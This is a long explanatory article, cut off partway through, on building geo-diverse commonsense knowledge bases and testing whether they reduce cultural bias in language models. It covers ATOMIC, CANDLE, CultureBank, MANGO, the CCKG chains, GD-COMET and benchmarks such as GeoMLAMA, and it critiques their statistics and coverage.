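# Can geo-diverse commonsense knowledge bases reduce cultural bias in language models, and how can one test whether the knowledge transfers?

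## What is geo-diverse commonsense, and when is a language model culturally biased?

Geo-diverse commonsense is everyday knowledge that people in one region share but that may not hold elsewhere, because customs or geography differ. Yin, Bansal and colleagues (2022) explain the idea in *GEOMLAMA* with the color of a bride's dress, which is usually white at an American wedding and normally red at a traditional wedding in China or India. People in each country know this so well that they rarely have a reason to mention it. Other examples are the staple food and which side of the car the driver sits on.

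Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from text, and some parts of the world supply far more of that text than others. A model might, for example, give every bride a white dress. An apparently simple remedy is to collect short statements about the practices, foods and norms of many named cultures (a cultural knowledge base) and supply them to the model through training or in the prompt. Researchers call this knowledge injection. Whether it reduces bias depends on where the bias came from and how bias is defined.

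### Where a model's common sense comes from

A language model assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers have the model predict hidden or next words in an enormous body of text, and adjust the parameters slightly each time to make the actual word more probable. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers. Neither step marks a statement as true in Ohio but false in Chengdu unless the surrounding text does.

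A commonsense knowledge base, by contrast, holds everyday knowledge as explicit statements, called assertions. In ConceptNet, one of the older knowledge bases, each assertion joins two terms by a labelled relation, as in (dog, HasA, tail). *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million assertions, drawn from volunteers, online games and above all Wiktionary, a free dictionary. Much of ConceptNet concerns words more than daily life. *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) classes 90% of the 3.4 million English entries in a later release as taxonomy or vocabulary.

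Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built *ATOMIC* to capture knowledge that ConceptNet mostly lacks, namely what comes before and after an ordinary event, and why people do it. They took about 24,000 short events from stories, books and similar sources, such as "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee". They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, questions such as whether PersonX needs to do anything first and what PersonX will want to do next. Up to three workers answered each question in their own words, giving up to four answers each. The answers yielded 877,000 if-then assertions under nine relations, including xNeed (what PersonX had to do beforehand), xIntent (why PersonX did it) and oReact (how other people feel about it).

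Some of the answers reflect where they were written. In one, PersonX adds cream and sugar after making the coffee. In another, PersonX "needs to dial 911" to call the police, which is right in the United States and Canada, but the number in China is 110. Sap and colleagues name the platform but not the workers' countries, though they compare the pay with the federal minimum wage. Bhatia and Shwartz (2023) state in *GD-COMET* that the workers were North American. Other workers on the same platform judged a sample of the assertions and accepted 86.2% of them, but this check was very unlikely to catch the slant because people who dial 911 at home would see nothing wrong with that answer.

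A fixed list also runs out as soon as someone mentions an event that isn't on it. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, got around this by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on the list itself. They turned each assertion into one string of words made up of a subject s ("PersonX goes to the mall"), a relation r (xIntent) and an object o ("to buy clothes"). Training then lowered the quantity

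L = − Σ log P(xₜ | all words before xₜ),

where the sum runs over the words of the object only. In plain terms, the model learns to write the object when it sees the subject and the relation. After training, a user can enter an event that ATOMIC never contained and get a fresh inference. Human judges found 77.5% of COMET's top answers about unseen events plausible, against about 86% for the inferences that people had written.

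Not all of this knowledge came from the knowledge base. In a parallel experiment on ConceptNet, the only training entry about mangoes was that people use them for salsa. The pretrained model nevertheless produced "mango IsA fruit", while a copy without pretraining produced "mango IsA spice". Hwang and colleagues then used an enlarged ATOMIC of 1.33 million entries and tested only on subjects absent from the training set. Judges accepted 36.6% of the answers from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, before any training on the knowledge base, and 72.5% afterwards. Since the training set had nothing on the test subjects, the model's knowledge of them must have come largely from pretraining. Hwang and colleagues therefore suggest that COMET training may teach a model an "interface" for expressing what it has already stored, more than it teaches new knowledge, though they leave the question open.

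If they are right, the slant has two sources. The pretraining text may contain little about, say, a Nigerian naming ceremony, and the model also applies the crowd workers' sense of what normally follows from what to that ceremony. Bhatia and Shwartz, who built a version of COMET that trains on cultural assertions first, illustrate the problem with "PersonX eats a dutch baby". The original COMET took the phrase literally, although a Dutch baby is a kind of pancake. This is slightly odd evidence of cultural bias, since Americans eat Dutch babies too. The error reveals a missing dish name, which a North American outlook would not by itself produce.

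Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020) give a better example in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*. They suggest that most Americans invited to a wedding would expect it to take a few hours and have around a hundred guests, while many Indians would set aside several days and expect anything from several hundred guests to over a thousand. People in the two countries thus draw different inferences from the same word. Acharya and colleagues criticized earlier work for treating common sense as "a universal monolith", and they asked people in both countries adapted ATOMIC questions about six rituals. The 77 responses showed that the format can capture cultural differences, but they were too few for statistical analysis.

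The tests researchers use to measure progress seem to have a similar origin. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) examined 29 benchmark papers that relied on human annotators. Seventeen reported nothing about who the annotators were, and the four that mentioned a country or region all referred to North America. So a model could have a strong North American slant and still do well on standard tests.

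### Three meanings of cultural bias

The simplest meaning is that a model answers questions about some regions less accurately than questions about others. Let Acc(A) be the number of items about region A that the model answers correctly, divided by the number of items about region A. The regional gap between A and B is then

G(A, B) = Acc(A) − Acc(B).

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, everyday questions in English about five countries. Its accuracy was 0.81 on questions about the United States and 0.44 on questions about Iran, a gap of 0.37.

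G can shrink because the model gets worse on the United States, so it has to be read alongside the two accuracies behind it. The items also have to be comparable across countries. In another of their tests, Shen and colleagues hid the country in a sentence and had the model fill it in, and GPT-4 scored 0.90 for India and 0.70 for the United States. But "Ayurveda is a traditional ... system of medicine" makes India easy to guess, whereas a sentence about people spending a lot of money on clothes every year fits a great many countries. Shen and colleagues warn against comparing countries on that test.

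A model can also have a Western default, meaning that it answers a prompt that names no culture as if the setting were Western, for example by saying that the bride wears white. One can measure this by removing the country name from a prompt and checking which country's answer the output matches. The default isn't always a mistake, because a user in Ohio who asks about a wedding probably means an American one. It becomes a bias when the model treats one region's customs as the norm for everyone, or when it ignores hints that the user lives somewhere else.

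The last meaning is stereotyped judgement, where the model assigns a trait to a person, or judges them, based on their culture. For example, it might make a character poor because she has a Nigerian name, or rate a job applicant as less competent for the same reason. A model can do this even if all its facts about Nigeria are right. Whether cultural knowledge changes such judgements is a separate question.

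A remedy could work on one of these and miss the others. Suppose a model learns the assertion "brides in China traditionally wear red". It now answers correctly when the question mentions China, and the regional gap narrows. But the prompt "The bride walked in wearing" contains no cue for that fact, so white stays the most probable colour and the default is as strong as before. Developers could instead weaken the default without adding any facts, by training the model to ask which country the user has in mind. A training set that raises accuracy by five points for every region teaches the model a good deal but leaves the gaps between regions unchanged.

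Geo-diverse knowledge could even make stereotyping worse, because benchmarks usually count the majority answer as correct. A model that says every Chinese bride wears red gets full marks on the wedding question, even though many wear white, but it has also become more likely to treat a whole population as uniform.

### What the early tests found

GeoMLAMA, a benchmark by Yin and colleagues, consists of 3,125 fill-in-the-blank prompts in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili about the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya. Annotators from the five countries chose 16 topics that exist everywhere but differ in detail, such as traffic rules, measurement units, funerals and how people dry their clothes. They avoided the names of festivals and presidents so that rare words would not determine the result. Yin and colleagues then surveyed 33 people and kept only the answers that a majority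 supported.

A typical prompt reads "In traditional Chinese weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually" followed by a blank, with a list of candidates such as red, white, yellow, black and blue. For each candidate e, the researchers computed the average log probability that the model gives to the word in the blank. Common words have an advantage here whatever the country: a model may prefer "knives" to "chopsticks" merely because knives turn up more often in its training text. They therefore subtracted the score that the same candidate gets when the prompt names no country:

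sₑ = lₑ − l′ₑ.

What remains is the difference that the country's name makes.

Eleven multilingual models, all small by later standards, mostly scored between 30% and 40%, 2 to 15 points better than guessing. Larger versions of the same model beat the smallest by less than 2.5 points. A country's own language was usually not the best for questions about it. Iran was the only exception, and Persian was also the best language for questions about the United States. Yin and colleagues suspect that people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows, so facts about China may appear more often in English text than in Chinese. Their evidence is Wikipedia word counts for one topic, staple foods, and some of those counts are as low as three, so this explanation remains a guess.

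People were most surprised that, when the prompt named no country, India's answers fitted best for most models and American answers fared poorly. Staple foods again offer a possible reason. In English Wikipedia, "rice" occurs with "staple food" 1,040 times and "bread" only 33 times. American influence on the internet doesn't guarantee that American habits dominate every topic.

For four of the eleven models, the paper's appendix gives identical figures, to two decimal places, with and without the country name. That looks like a copying error, so the published numbers support the claim only for the other seven. Among those seven, the largest mT5 model, prompted in English, matched Kenya's answers 57.5% of the time when the prompt named no country, but only 34.4% when it named Kenya. The subtraction probably explains the drop, since it removes answers the model would have produced anyway, including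 correct ones. The two sets of scores therefore can't be compared as "before and after naming the country".

Shen and colleagues reused GeoMLAMA two years later on models fine-tuned to follow instructions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models from the Vicuna, Falcon and Llama 2 families. They added two tests built on statements that are true everywhere, such as "Water freezes into ice when cooled." The model had to say whether the statement is true in a given country in the first test, and choose the one country where it is most likely to be true in the second. GPT-4 showed much more of some kinds of bias than others.

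| GPT-4 | US | China | India | Iran | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cultural questions, in English | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| The same, in the country's main or official language tested | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Accepts a universal statement as true there, in English | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Share of universal statements it assigns to the country, in English | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

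GPT-4 did at least as well on China as on the United States, yet it picked the United States about three times as often when any country would have been equally right. Across all the models combined, the United States came up 6.8 times as often as Kenya. This doesn't strictly contradict GeoMLAMA's result. Choosing a country for a fact about ice is a different task from filling in a wedding colour with no country given, and a forced choice among five equally good options may exaggerate a slight leaning. But it does suggest that evidence against a Western default in one task shouldn't be relied on for another.

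The accuracies rest on only 25 questions per country, because GeoMLAMA's 125 prompts per country in each language are five wordings of each question. China's lead of 0.04 over the United States therefore amounts to one question. The gap of 0.37 between the United States and Iran is about nine questions, with a standard error of roughly 0.13 if one treats the 25 as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The scoring was also generous, since an answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the output. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures, which date from 2022 to 2024, don't show how a current model would score.

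Two newer benchmarks have far more than 25 questions. BLEnD tests everyday facts about a country, such as what people commonly eat, how they celebrate holidays and what their working life is like. It compares a model's answers with those of people from that place, so it is well suited to measuring gaps in performance between regions.

NormAd tests whether a model can judge what behaviour is socially acceptable in a given country. The model reads a short story in which someone does something in a social situation, such as dinner at a host's home, and decides whether the action is acceptable there. Some versions give the model only the country's name, while others also give the local rule, so a researcher can distinguish a model that lacks knowledge of the norm from one that misapplies the norm even when given it.

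## How are cultural knowledge bases made, and what do they leave out?

Much everyday knowledge goes unwritten, but travellers, emigrants and encyclopedia editors record some. Researchers have searched web pages, Wikipedia and social media for statements of this knowledge, and more recently have asked language models to write them.

### Collecting what people have written

Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, built CANDLE from 365 million English web pages. It holds 1.1 million assertions about 386 "cultural groups", of which only 272 are places, 14 are religions and 100 are occupations. Its cultural knowledge therefore includes facts about jobs, such as that firefighters "use ladders to reach fires".

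Almost all of the work lies in throwing text away. For food in 196 countries, the program starts with about 8 billion sentences and proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps sentences that name a country or its people, which leaves 300 million.
2. Hand-written grammar rules keep general statements ("Germans like their currywurst") and discard personal ones ("I visited Germany to eat currywurst"). About 13 million remain.
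3. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another compares each sentence with "This text is about food". A sentence stays if the model gives this a probability of at least 0.5 and gives no off-topic label, such as politics or business, more than 0.3. That leaves 769,000.
4. A clustering program groups sentences with similar meanings into 42,000 clusters. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, writes a one-sentence summary of the larger ones.
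5. The program marks the terms that most sentences in a cluster share, such as the name of a dish.
6. It scores the clusters and removes advertisements, repeated text and false matches such as "German Shepherd". About 8,800 clusters survive.

The score is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1: the size of the cluster, its distinctiveness, the share of nouns in its summary, and the probability from step 3 that it is on topic. Distinctiveness starts from the ratio

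IDF(c) = Σ size(c′) / Σ size(c′) · σ(c, c′),

where both sums run over all clusters c′ on the same topic, for instance food in every country. The factor σ is 1 if the two summaries mean nearly the same thing once the country names are hidden, and 0 otherwise. If a tenth of all the sentences make roughly the same claim about some country or other, the ratio is 10. If only one in a thousand does, it is 1,000. The program then takes the logarithm and rescales it.

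Across all topics, the 1.1 million sentences form about 60,000 clusters. One summary reads "The bride usually wears red in a traditional Chinese wedding." Four other examples on Chinese clothing concern white at funerals, new clothes at New Year, opera costumes, and yellow reserved for the emperor. Asked for sentences on the same subject, GPT-3 wrote about jeans, T-shirts and winter coats. Nguyen and colleagues regard such statements as too general, and crowd workers rated CANDLE's assertions as more distinctive than GPT-3's (0.89 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 2) and about equally plausible (1.25 against 1.26). But on an ordinary day, a person in Chengdu is much more likely to be wearing jeans than anything on CANDLE's list. A model that learns from such a list learns how China differs from other countries but rather little about how most people there live.

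In *No Culture Left Behind*, Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built their collection, CultureAtlas, from Wikipedia because its editors argue over a page until they reach common ground. They began with each country's pages on topics such as dining etiquette, marriage and holidays, and followed links up to two steps further. They also took the version of each page in the country's main language and translated it into English. Language models then separated general statements from one-off facts, rewrote each sentence to make sense alone, and recorded whom it concerned: the region, ethnic group, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation. Of 907,000 sentences, 127,000 remained. One example is that people in Bhutan may wear colourfully patterned silk kira (a woman's wrapped dress) on special occasions.

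The extra fields matter because customs differ within a country. Fung and colleagues explain that at Chinese New Year, people in Beijing and Shanghai give red envelopes with large sums to a few close relatives, while people in Hong Kong, Macau and Guangdong give small sums to many acquaintances. A single assertion about this custom in "China" would be wrong for one group or the other.

Human judges accepted 49.5% of the original Wikipedia sentences and 93.2% of the rewritten ones, so the processing clearly helped. It's less clear how reliable the second figure is. The paper describes ten random samples per step and five judges, which would give fifty yes-or-no verdicts, and fifty verdicts can't produce 93.2%. The judges identified with places such as the United States, China, Korea and India, so probably nobody from Bhutan checked the sentence about the kira.

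Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) objected in *CultureBank* that formal sources miss much of daily life, and that earlier knowledge bases present each custom as if everyone in the group followed it. They gathered 720,000 English comments on TikTok posts with the hashtags #culturaldifference and #cultureshock. A small classifier picked out the 400,000 comments that seemed to be about culture. Llama 2 then divided the content of each comment into fields such as the group, the setting, the behaviour and whether the commenter agreed that people behave this way. A clustering program grouped similar statements and dropped clusters with fewer than five, and another model summarized the rest. After a check for offensive content, 11,754 entries, or "descriptors", remained. The same method produced another 11,236 from Reddit.

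Each descriptor has an agreement level. If aᵢ is 1 when comment i agrees with the statement and 0 when it doesn't, the level is

A = (1/n) Σ aᵢ, with n ≥ 5,

rounded to one decimal place. The entry that Norwegians eat candy only on Saturdays has a level of 0.8, and the entry that tipping is uncommon in Australia has 0.5.

This improves on a flat "Norwegians eat candy on Saturdays", but 0.8 is a share of comments, not the share of Norwegians who keep the rule, and some of the commenters may be tourists. Most of the groups are also small. Of the 1,169 descriptors that the researchers set aside for testing, 924 come from 20 comments or fewer. A level of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.09 with 20 comments and about 0.18 with five. It is also unclear what a low level means, because the printed instructions were for Llama 2 to write 1 for a norm and 0 for a taboo, which isn't the same as agreement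 and disagreement. The summarizing model was instructed to include only the dominant opinion, so the wording of an entry can hide dissent that is reflected in its level.

Four annotators judged 200 descriptors. They found 84.5% meaningful and could trace 93.3% to related information online. They didn't judge whether the descriptors were true, since personal reports are hard to verify. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people mostly post about foreign customs that surprise them, so hashtags about culture shock overstate differences. CANDLE's ranking also overstates differences, though in a different way. Some descriptors are uninformative, such as one that Americans in France "experience culture shock", which has an agreement level of 0.9.

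### Asking a language model instead

In the CANDLE paper, Nguyen and three colleagues called knowledge bases drawn from language models "inherently problematic" because nobody can trace an assertion to a source. Two years later, Nguyen and two of them built such a knowledge base, MANGO, which contains 167,000 assertions from GPT-3.5 and is described in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024).

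They used two kinds of prompt with GPT-3.5. One named a concept, such as chopsticks, and left the cultures to the model. The other named a culture, such as Japan, and left the concepts to the model. They didn't prompt for every pairing of a concept with a culture because there are too many and many make no sense. Every prompt included five examples in which two cultures view the same thing differently, for instance rice as a staple in East Asia and a side dish in Europe. These examples probably helped to avoid bland sentences like those GPT-3 had written about Chinese clothing.

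The first concepts came from CANDLE and ConceptNet, and the first 286 cultures came from CANDLE. New concepts and cultures in the answers then became prompts for a second round. After filtering, about 508,000 assertions remained, and GPT-3.5 wrote one sentence for each cluster of similar ones. For example, the model had generated several versions of the statement that people in Japan don't usually tip and may find it rude, and these became a single entry with a frequency of 9. The whole job cost $112 and took less than five hours.

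In MANGO, a frequency of 9 means that GPT-3.5 produced versions of the statement nine times. In CANDLE, a large cluster means that many sentences on the web make the claim. This evidence is imperfect too, because websites copy from each other, but a reader can open the pages. MANGO has about 11,000 names for cultures, but some refer to the same culture, such as "Japan", "Japanese" and "Japanese culture". The clustering program sorted all the names into 1,610 groups.

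Crowd workers rated 300 assertions each from MANGO and CANDLE on a scale from 0 to 2. MANGO averaged 1.53 and CANDLE 1.42 on whether a statement was really cultural knowledge, and 1.61 and 1.54 on avoiding stereotypes. The differences are statistically significant but small, and the raters agreed with each other only modestly. About a fifth of the raters said they weren't familiar with the cultures and had to look things up. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most workers on the platform come from the United States and India. These workers could easily miss a plausible mistake about a country such as Kyrgyzstan.

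### Single facts and chains

Most of these assertions are isolated facts. "Tipping is uncommon in Japan" describes a custom, but not what a waiter would do if a customer left money on the table. Many customs are also sequences whose order matters. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Indonesian couple's path from proposal to marriage, which loses much of its sense when split into separate statements.

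The Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph (CCKG) was extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4o and uses ATOMIC's if-then format. Each assertion links two actions by one of five relations. Three of the relations come from ATOMIC, and the other two, xNext and oNext, are new. In the relation names, x is the person who acts and o is anyone else.

| Relation | What it links | Example from Tonga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
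| xNeed | An action and what x must do first | Cook a meal → gather ingredients |
| xEffect | An action and its effect on x | Give a gift → get thanked |
| xNext | An action and what x will want to do next | Buy groceries → cook |
| oEffect | An action and its effect on others | Insult someone → they feel angry |
| oNext | An action and what others will want to do next | Call the police → they dispatch officers |

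A chain is a series of such links in which each action leads to the next. Tonga and colleagues use breakfast in Indonesia to show how a chain is built. GPT-4o first writes as many if-then assertions about the subject as it can. The program then takes an assertion with the relation xNext or oNext and prompts GPT-4o for the smaller steps between its two actions and for what might happen afterwards.

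Suppose the first assertion in this format is that someone who wakes up early will want to buy nasi uduk, rice cooked in coconut milk. GPT-4o might add the intermediate steps of walking to a street stall and choosing side dishes, then the later steps of carrying the packets home and eating with the family. The isolated fact that people in Jakarta often eat nasi uduk in the morning is enough to answer a question about what they eat. The chain could also help a model infer why a woman in a story leaves the house at six and comes back with four packets.

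If a new action closely resembles one already in the graph (a similarity above 0.8), the program reuses the old one, which joins separate chains together. It keeps at most six continuations of any action and repeats the expansion three times. Tonga and colleagues built these graphs for 65 everyday subjects in China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt. For the four countries where English isn't the main language, they built one version in English and another in the national language. This produced 37,363 assertions in English and 16,709 in the other languages.

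### How native speakers rated the chains

Tonga and colleagues recruited two raters for each country. All were native speakers who had lived there for at least ten years and whose parents were also from there, which makes them much better qualified than anonymous crowd workers. The raters judged whether each assertion was correct and whether it was specific to the country's culture rather than true almost everywhere. They also judged whether whole chains made sense. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

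| Country and language | Culturally relevant | Correct | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| China, English | 80.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 |
| China, Chinese | 59.1 | 85.2 | 59.9 |
| Egypt, English | 56.9 | 89.2 | 96.1 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 13.4 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Japan, English | 72.7 | 88.3 | 42.9 |
| Japan, Japanese | 55.9 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia, English | 40.0 | 81.0 | 72.2 |
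| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.1 | 70.7 | 73.9 |

The difference is largest for Egypt, where the raters found 56.9% of the English assertions culturally relevant but only 13.4% of the Arabic ones. They accepted 82.8% of the Arabic assertions as correct, so GPT-4o was mostly writing things that are true of people in general, much like the examples in the table of relations, rather than inventing Egyptian customs. Checking only for correctness would have missed this problem almost completely.

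Tonga and colleagues had expected a culture's own language to represent it best. They think it probably didn't because GPT-4o was trained on less text in the other languages. Their use of Modern Standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and schools, may also have contributed, since Egyptians talk about breakfast in Egyptian Arabic.

A shortage of text doesn't explain why England ties with Indonesia for the lowest relevance among the English versions, since English is GPT-4o's strongest language. Yin and colleagues' suggestion that people don't write down what is familiar may fit better. English text about Egypt or China often comes from people explaining the country to outsiders, and they pick out what is unusual. If that explanation is right, the high scores for China and Japan partly reflect how guidebooks describe those countries. This remains a guess, and comparisons between countries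 are unreliable because each country had its own two raters.

The coherence scores are harder to interpret. The Egyptian raters rejected about 42 of the 393 English links they saw but only about two of the 50 chains that contained those links, so they must have accepted quite a few chains with a link they considered wrong. In Japan, the English chains did much worse than the Japanese ones, possibly because they were longer, averaging 18 links compared with four. But Egypt's English chains were nearly as long, and almost all of them passed.

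The ratings don't mean that everyone should extract cultural knowledge in English. Indonesia's two versions were about equally relevant, and when Tonga and colleagues later gave both sets to smaller models, the native-language assertions helped slightly more on average. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a current one may write better Arabic. The ratings show that a model can produce thousands of correct assertions about a country that contain very little about its culture.

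### What the collections leave out

CultureAtlas nominally has the widest coverage, with 193 countries and 2,557 ethnic and linguistic groups. But when Fung and colleagues counted the sentences about particular regions within each country, the United States had the most, and Haiti, Jamaica, Kuwait and Syria had none. Some of the zeros may be counting errors, since one of the paper's own test items is about Kuwait City. The tally by ethnic group includes 70 entries for the Hittites, whose empire fell more than 3,000 years ago, and 38 for the Igbo, one of the largest peoples in Nigeria. "Notre", a small language of Benin, has 112, presumably because the software matched the word in names like Notre-Dame. CultureAtlas must therefore describe well under 2,557 living cultures.

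Fung and colleagues would have liked people to write and check more of the entries, but they say it is extremely hard to find competent annotators for so many regions and groups, and that the usual crowdsourcing platforms over-represent Americans and other Westerners. Their point is fair, but it means the entries that most need checking are the least likely to be checked.

Almost all of these knowledge bases are built from English text. CANDLE uses English web pages and MANGO uses English prompts. CultureBank uses English comments because the open models that processed them were weak in other languages, though Shi and colleagues acknowledge that English can't fully express many customs. Even English Wikipedia's coverage of culture reflects what *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls WEIRD biases, those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and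 democratic societies. Adding other languages, as CultureAtlas does, helps only if the relevant pages exist in those languages. *WikiOriginQA* (2026), which builds questions from Wikipedia, reports that customs and foods from smaller language communities often have an article only in English or another major language.

Cultural knowledge bases usually group their entries by country. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) observes that language researchers rarely define culture and tend to use a region or a language in its place. CANDLE subdivides only the United States, with separate entries for its states but none for the states of India or the provinces of China. MANGO accepts any group that GPT-3.5 names, but the ethnic group with the most entries is "Amazonian tribes", a label that covers hundreds of peoples. CultureBank does better, with groups such as Italian Americans and international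 students, and Shi and colleagues urge others to record generation, region and class as well. Tonga and colleagues say they plan to use units smaller than the country.

Taking knowledge from one model to teach another is also circular. If GPT-3.5 has no information about how people in a particular Malian town greet a widow, the greeting won't be in MANGO. If its information is false, the next model is trained on the same mistake, with no source to check it against. Nguyen and colleagues admit that they don't know what text GPT-3.5 was trained on or where its gaps are. Tonga and colleagues chose countries about which they assumed GPT-4o already had a good deal of information. The method therefore works best for cultures that models already cover well, although these cultures need it least.

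Knowledge generated by a language model can still help language models. A small model can learn facts that only a larger one has stored. Even the same model may benefit, because it can store a fact but fail to use it when it's relevant. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a written list also has an advantage over knowledge stored in a model's parameters, because developers can read it, choose which assertions to use and see which one influenced an answer. They suggest searching the web for the source of each assertion afterwards. That would expose some fabricated assertions, but it can't reveal what GPT-3.5 left out.

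*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) recommends filling the gaps in existing collections with the help of language models, local communities or both. Only the communities can supply knowledge that nobody has written down, but they are much slower than models. CCKG's raters needed about three hours each just to check a few hundred assertions that GPT-4o had written.

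## What happened when a model was trained on a cultural knowledge base before its task?

CANDLE is a list of facts about many cultures, while ATOMIC is a list of if-then inferences written by North American crowd workers. In 2023 nobody had a large set of if-then inferences from other cultures, and collecting one by ATOMIC's method would have taken hundreds of thousands of answers. Bhatia and Shwartz instead trained a language model on CANDLE and then on a newer version of ATOMIC, hoping it would make if-then inferences about the foods, clothes and festivals in CANDLE. The result was GD-COMET, a "geo-diverse" version of COMET. Researchers call the CANDLE step intermediate training because it comes between general pretraining and training on a task.

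For "PersonX eats a dutch baby", the original COMET inferred that PersonX wants to throw up, drink water or "wash the baby", and that other people find PersonX disgusting and mean. GD-COMET inferred that PersonX wants a full stomach and feels satiated, and that other people feel a craving. These new answers would suit any meal, so they show only that GD-COMET treats a Dutch baby as food. One sentence in CANDLE describes a Dutch baby as a German pancake that goes in the oven instead of on the stove, with no mention of fullness or craving. If GD-COMET learned about the dish from that sentence, its answers would be a case of transfer, because it used the fact in a form that CANDLE doesn't contain.

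COMET is still in use, so its Western bias still matters. *K-SENSE* (2026) describes a system that uses COMET's inferences to look for signs of mental health conditions in social media posts. The paper lists this bias as a limitation and warns that COMET may misread non-Western idioms and slang more often.

### Training on CANDLE, then on ATOMIC-2020

Bhatia and Shwartz started from BART-Large, a language model that Hwang and colleagues had already turned into a version of COMET. It has about 400 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, pretrained it by damaging passages of text and having the model write out the original. Bhatia and Shwartz continued this exercise on 770,000 assertions from CANDLE. Take CANDLE's sentence about Chinese brides:

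- Original: The bride usually wears red in a traditional Chinese wedding.
- Damaged: The bride usually ____ in a traditional Chinese wedding.
- Target: The bride usually wears red in a traditional Chinese wedding.

Training lowers the same kind of sum as for COMET, but the sum covers every word of the original sentence, and the model starts from the damaged sentence instead of a subject and a relation. The model can copy most of the words from the damaged sentence. To fill in "wears red", it has to supply the knowledge itself and work out how many words are missing, because a single blank can replace any number of consecutive words.

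What the model can learn depends on which word the blank replaces. If it replaces "Chinese", the model is trained to predict the country from the custom, but if it replaces "usually", the model learns almost nothing about China. Bhatia and Shwartz trained for 50 passes over the data and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out text, so most words were probably blanked out at some point. They list four ways of altering the text: replacing individual words with blanks, deleting words without leaving a blank, replacing a run of words with one blank, and shuffling sentences. Shuffling doesn't change a CANDLE assertion on its own, because each assertion is a single sentence.

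They kept assertions whose CANDLE score was above 0.5 and describe these as "highly distinctive". That is a bit generous, since more than two thirds of the collection passes this threshold and distinctiveness makes up only a quarter of the score. Nguyen and colleagues count 681,793 assertions about places, so at least 88,000 of the 770,000 kept must concern religions or occupations. The places also include Western countries and the American states, which matters for interpreting the results.

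Bhatia and Shwartz call the resulting model GD-BART. They then trained it on ATOMIC-2020, Hwang and colleagues' enlarged version of ATOMIC, using the same method and settings as for the ordinary COMET. Little in ATOMIC-2020 would reinforce what the model had learned from CANDLE, since Hwang and colleagues removed even geographic facts, such as Shenzhen being in China.

The method therefore assumes that the cultural facts survive the ATOMIC-2020 training, but further training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Bhatia and Shwartz base their hope on an experiment by Bosselut and colleagues, who trained COMET once from a pretrained model and once from random parameters. Human judges accepted 56.45% of the inferences from the pretrained version and 49.50% of those from the randomly initialized one, so some knowledge from pretraining does carry over. The comparison also suggests that CANDLE's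 effect may be small, because removing all of pretraining lowered the acceptance rate by only seven points and CANDLE adds very little to pretraining. At roughly 70 characters per sentence, its 770,000 assertions come to about a three-thousandth of the 160 gigabytes of text on which BART was first trained.

### How people from five countries rated the inferences

In the intrinsic evaluation, people judged GD-COMET's inferences directly. Bhatia and Shwartz picked five items of clothing, five foods, five drinks and five festivals for each of five countries: India, South Korea, Nigeria, Iran and Indonesia. They put each item into a simple sentence such as "PersonX wears [concept] in [country]", giving 20 sentences per country. COMET and GD-COMET each generated five inferences for every sentence under each of 34 relations, or 3,400 inferences per country from each model.

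Ten graduate students, two from each culture, rated inferences from 0 (worst) to 3 (best) for cultural relevance, stereotype avoidance and linguistic accuracy. Cultural relevance means that an inference is accurate and fits the country's customs and values. In the table, the first number in each pair is for COMET and the second is for GD-COMET.

| Country | Cultural relevance | Stereotype avoidance | Linguistic accuracy |
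|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.32 → 2.62 | 2.16 → 2.54 | 2.65 → 2.73 |
| South Korea | 1.93 → 2.13 | 1.86 → 1.92 | 2.32 → 2.35 |
| Nigeria | 1.97 → 2.25 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 2.27 → 2.35 |
| Iran | 2.09 → 2.27 | 2.31 → 2.38 | 2.42 → 2.58 |
| Indonesia | 2.28 → 2.43 | 2.36 → 2.46 | 2.55 → 2.58 |

Cultural relevance rose in all five countries, by 0.22 on average, as one would expect if the model had retained the CANDLE facts. The two students from each country agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.66 for COMET's inferences and 0.70 for GD-COMET's (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

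The improvement in stereotype avoidance comes mostly from India. The other four countries gained 0.04 on average. The paper states that GD-COMET "consistently outperforms" COMET, but Nigeria's score fell. Nigeria and South Korea have identical GD-COMET scores on the last two scales, so one of the rows may contain a copying error.

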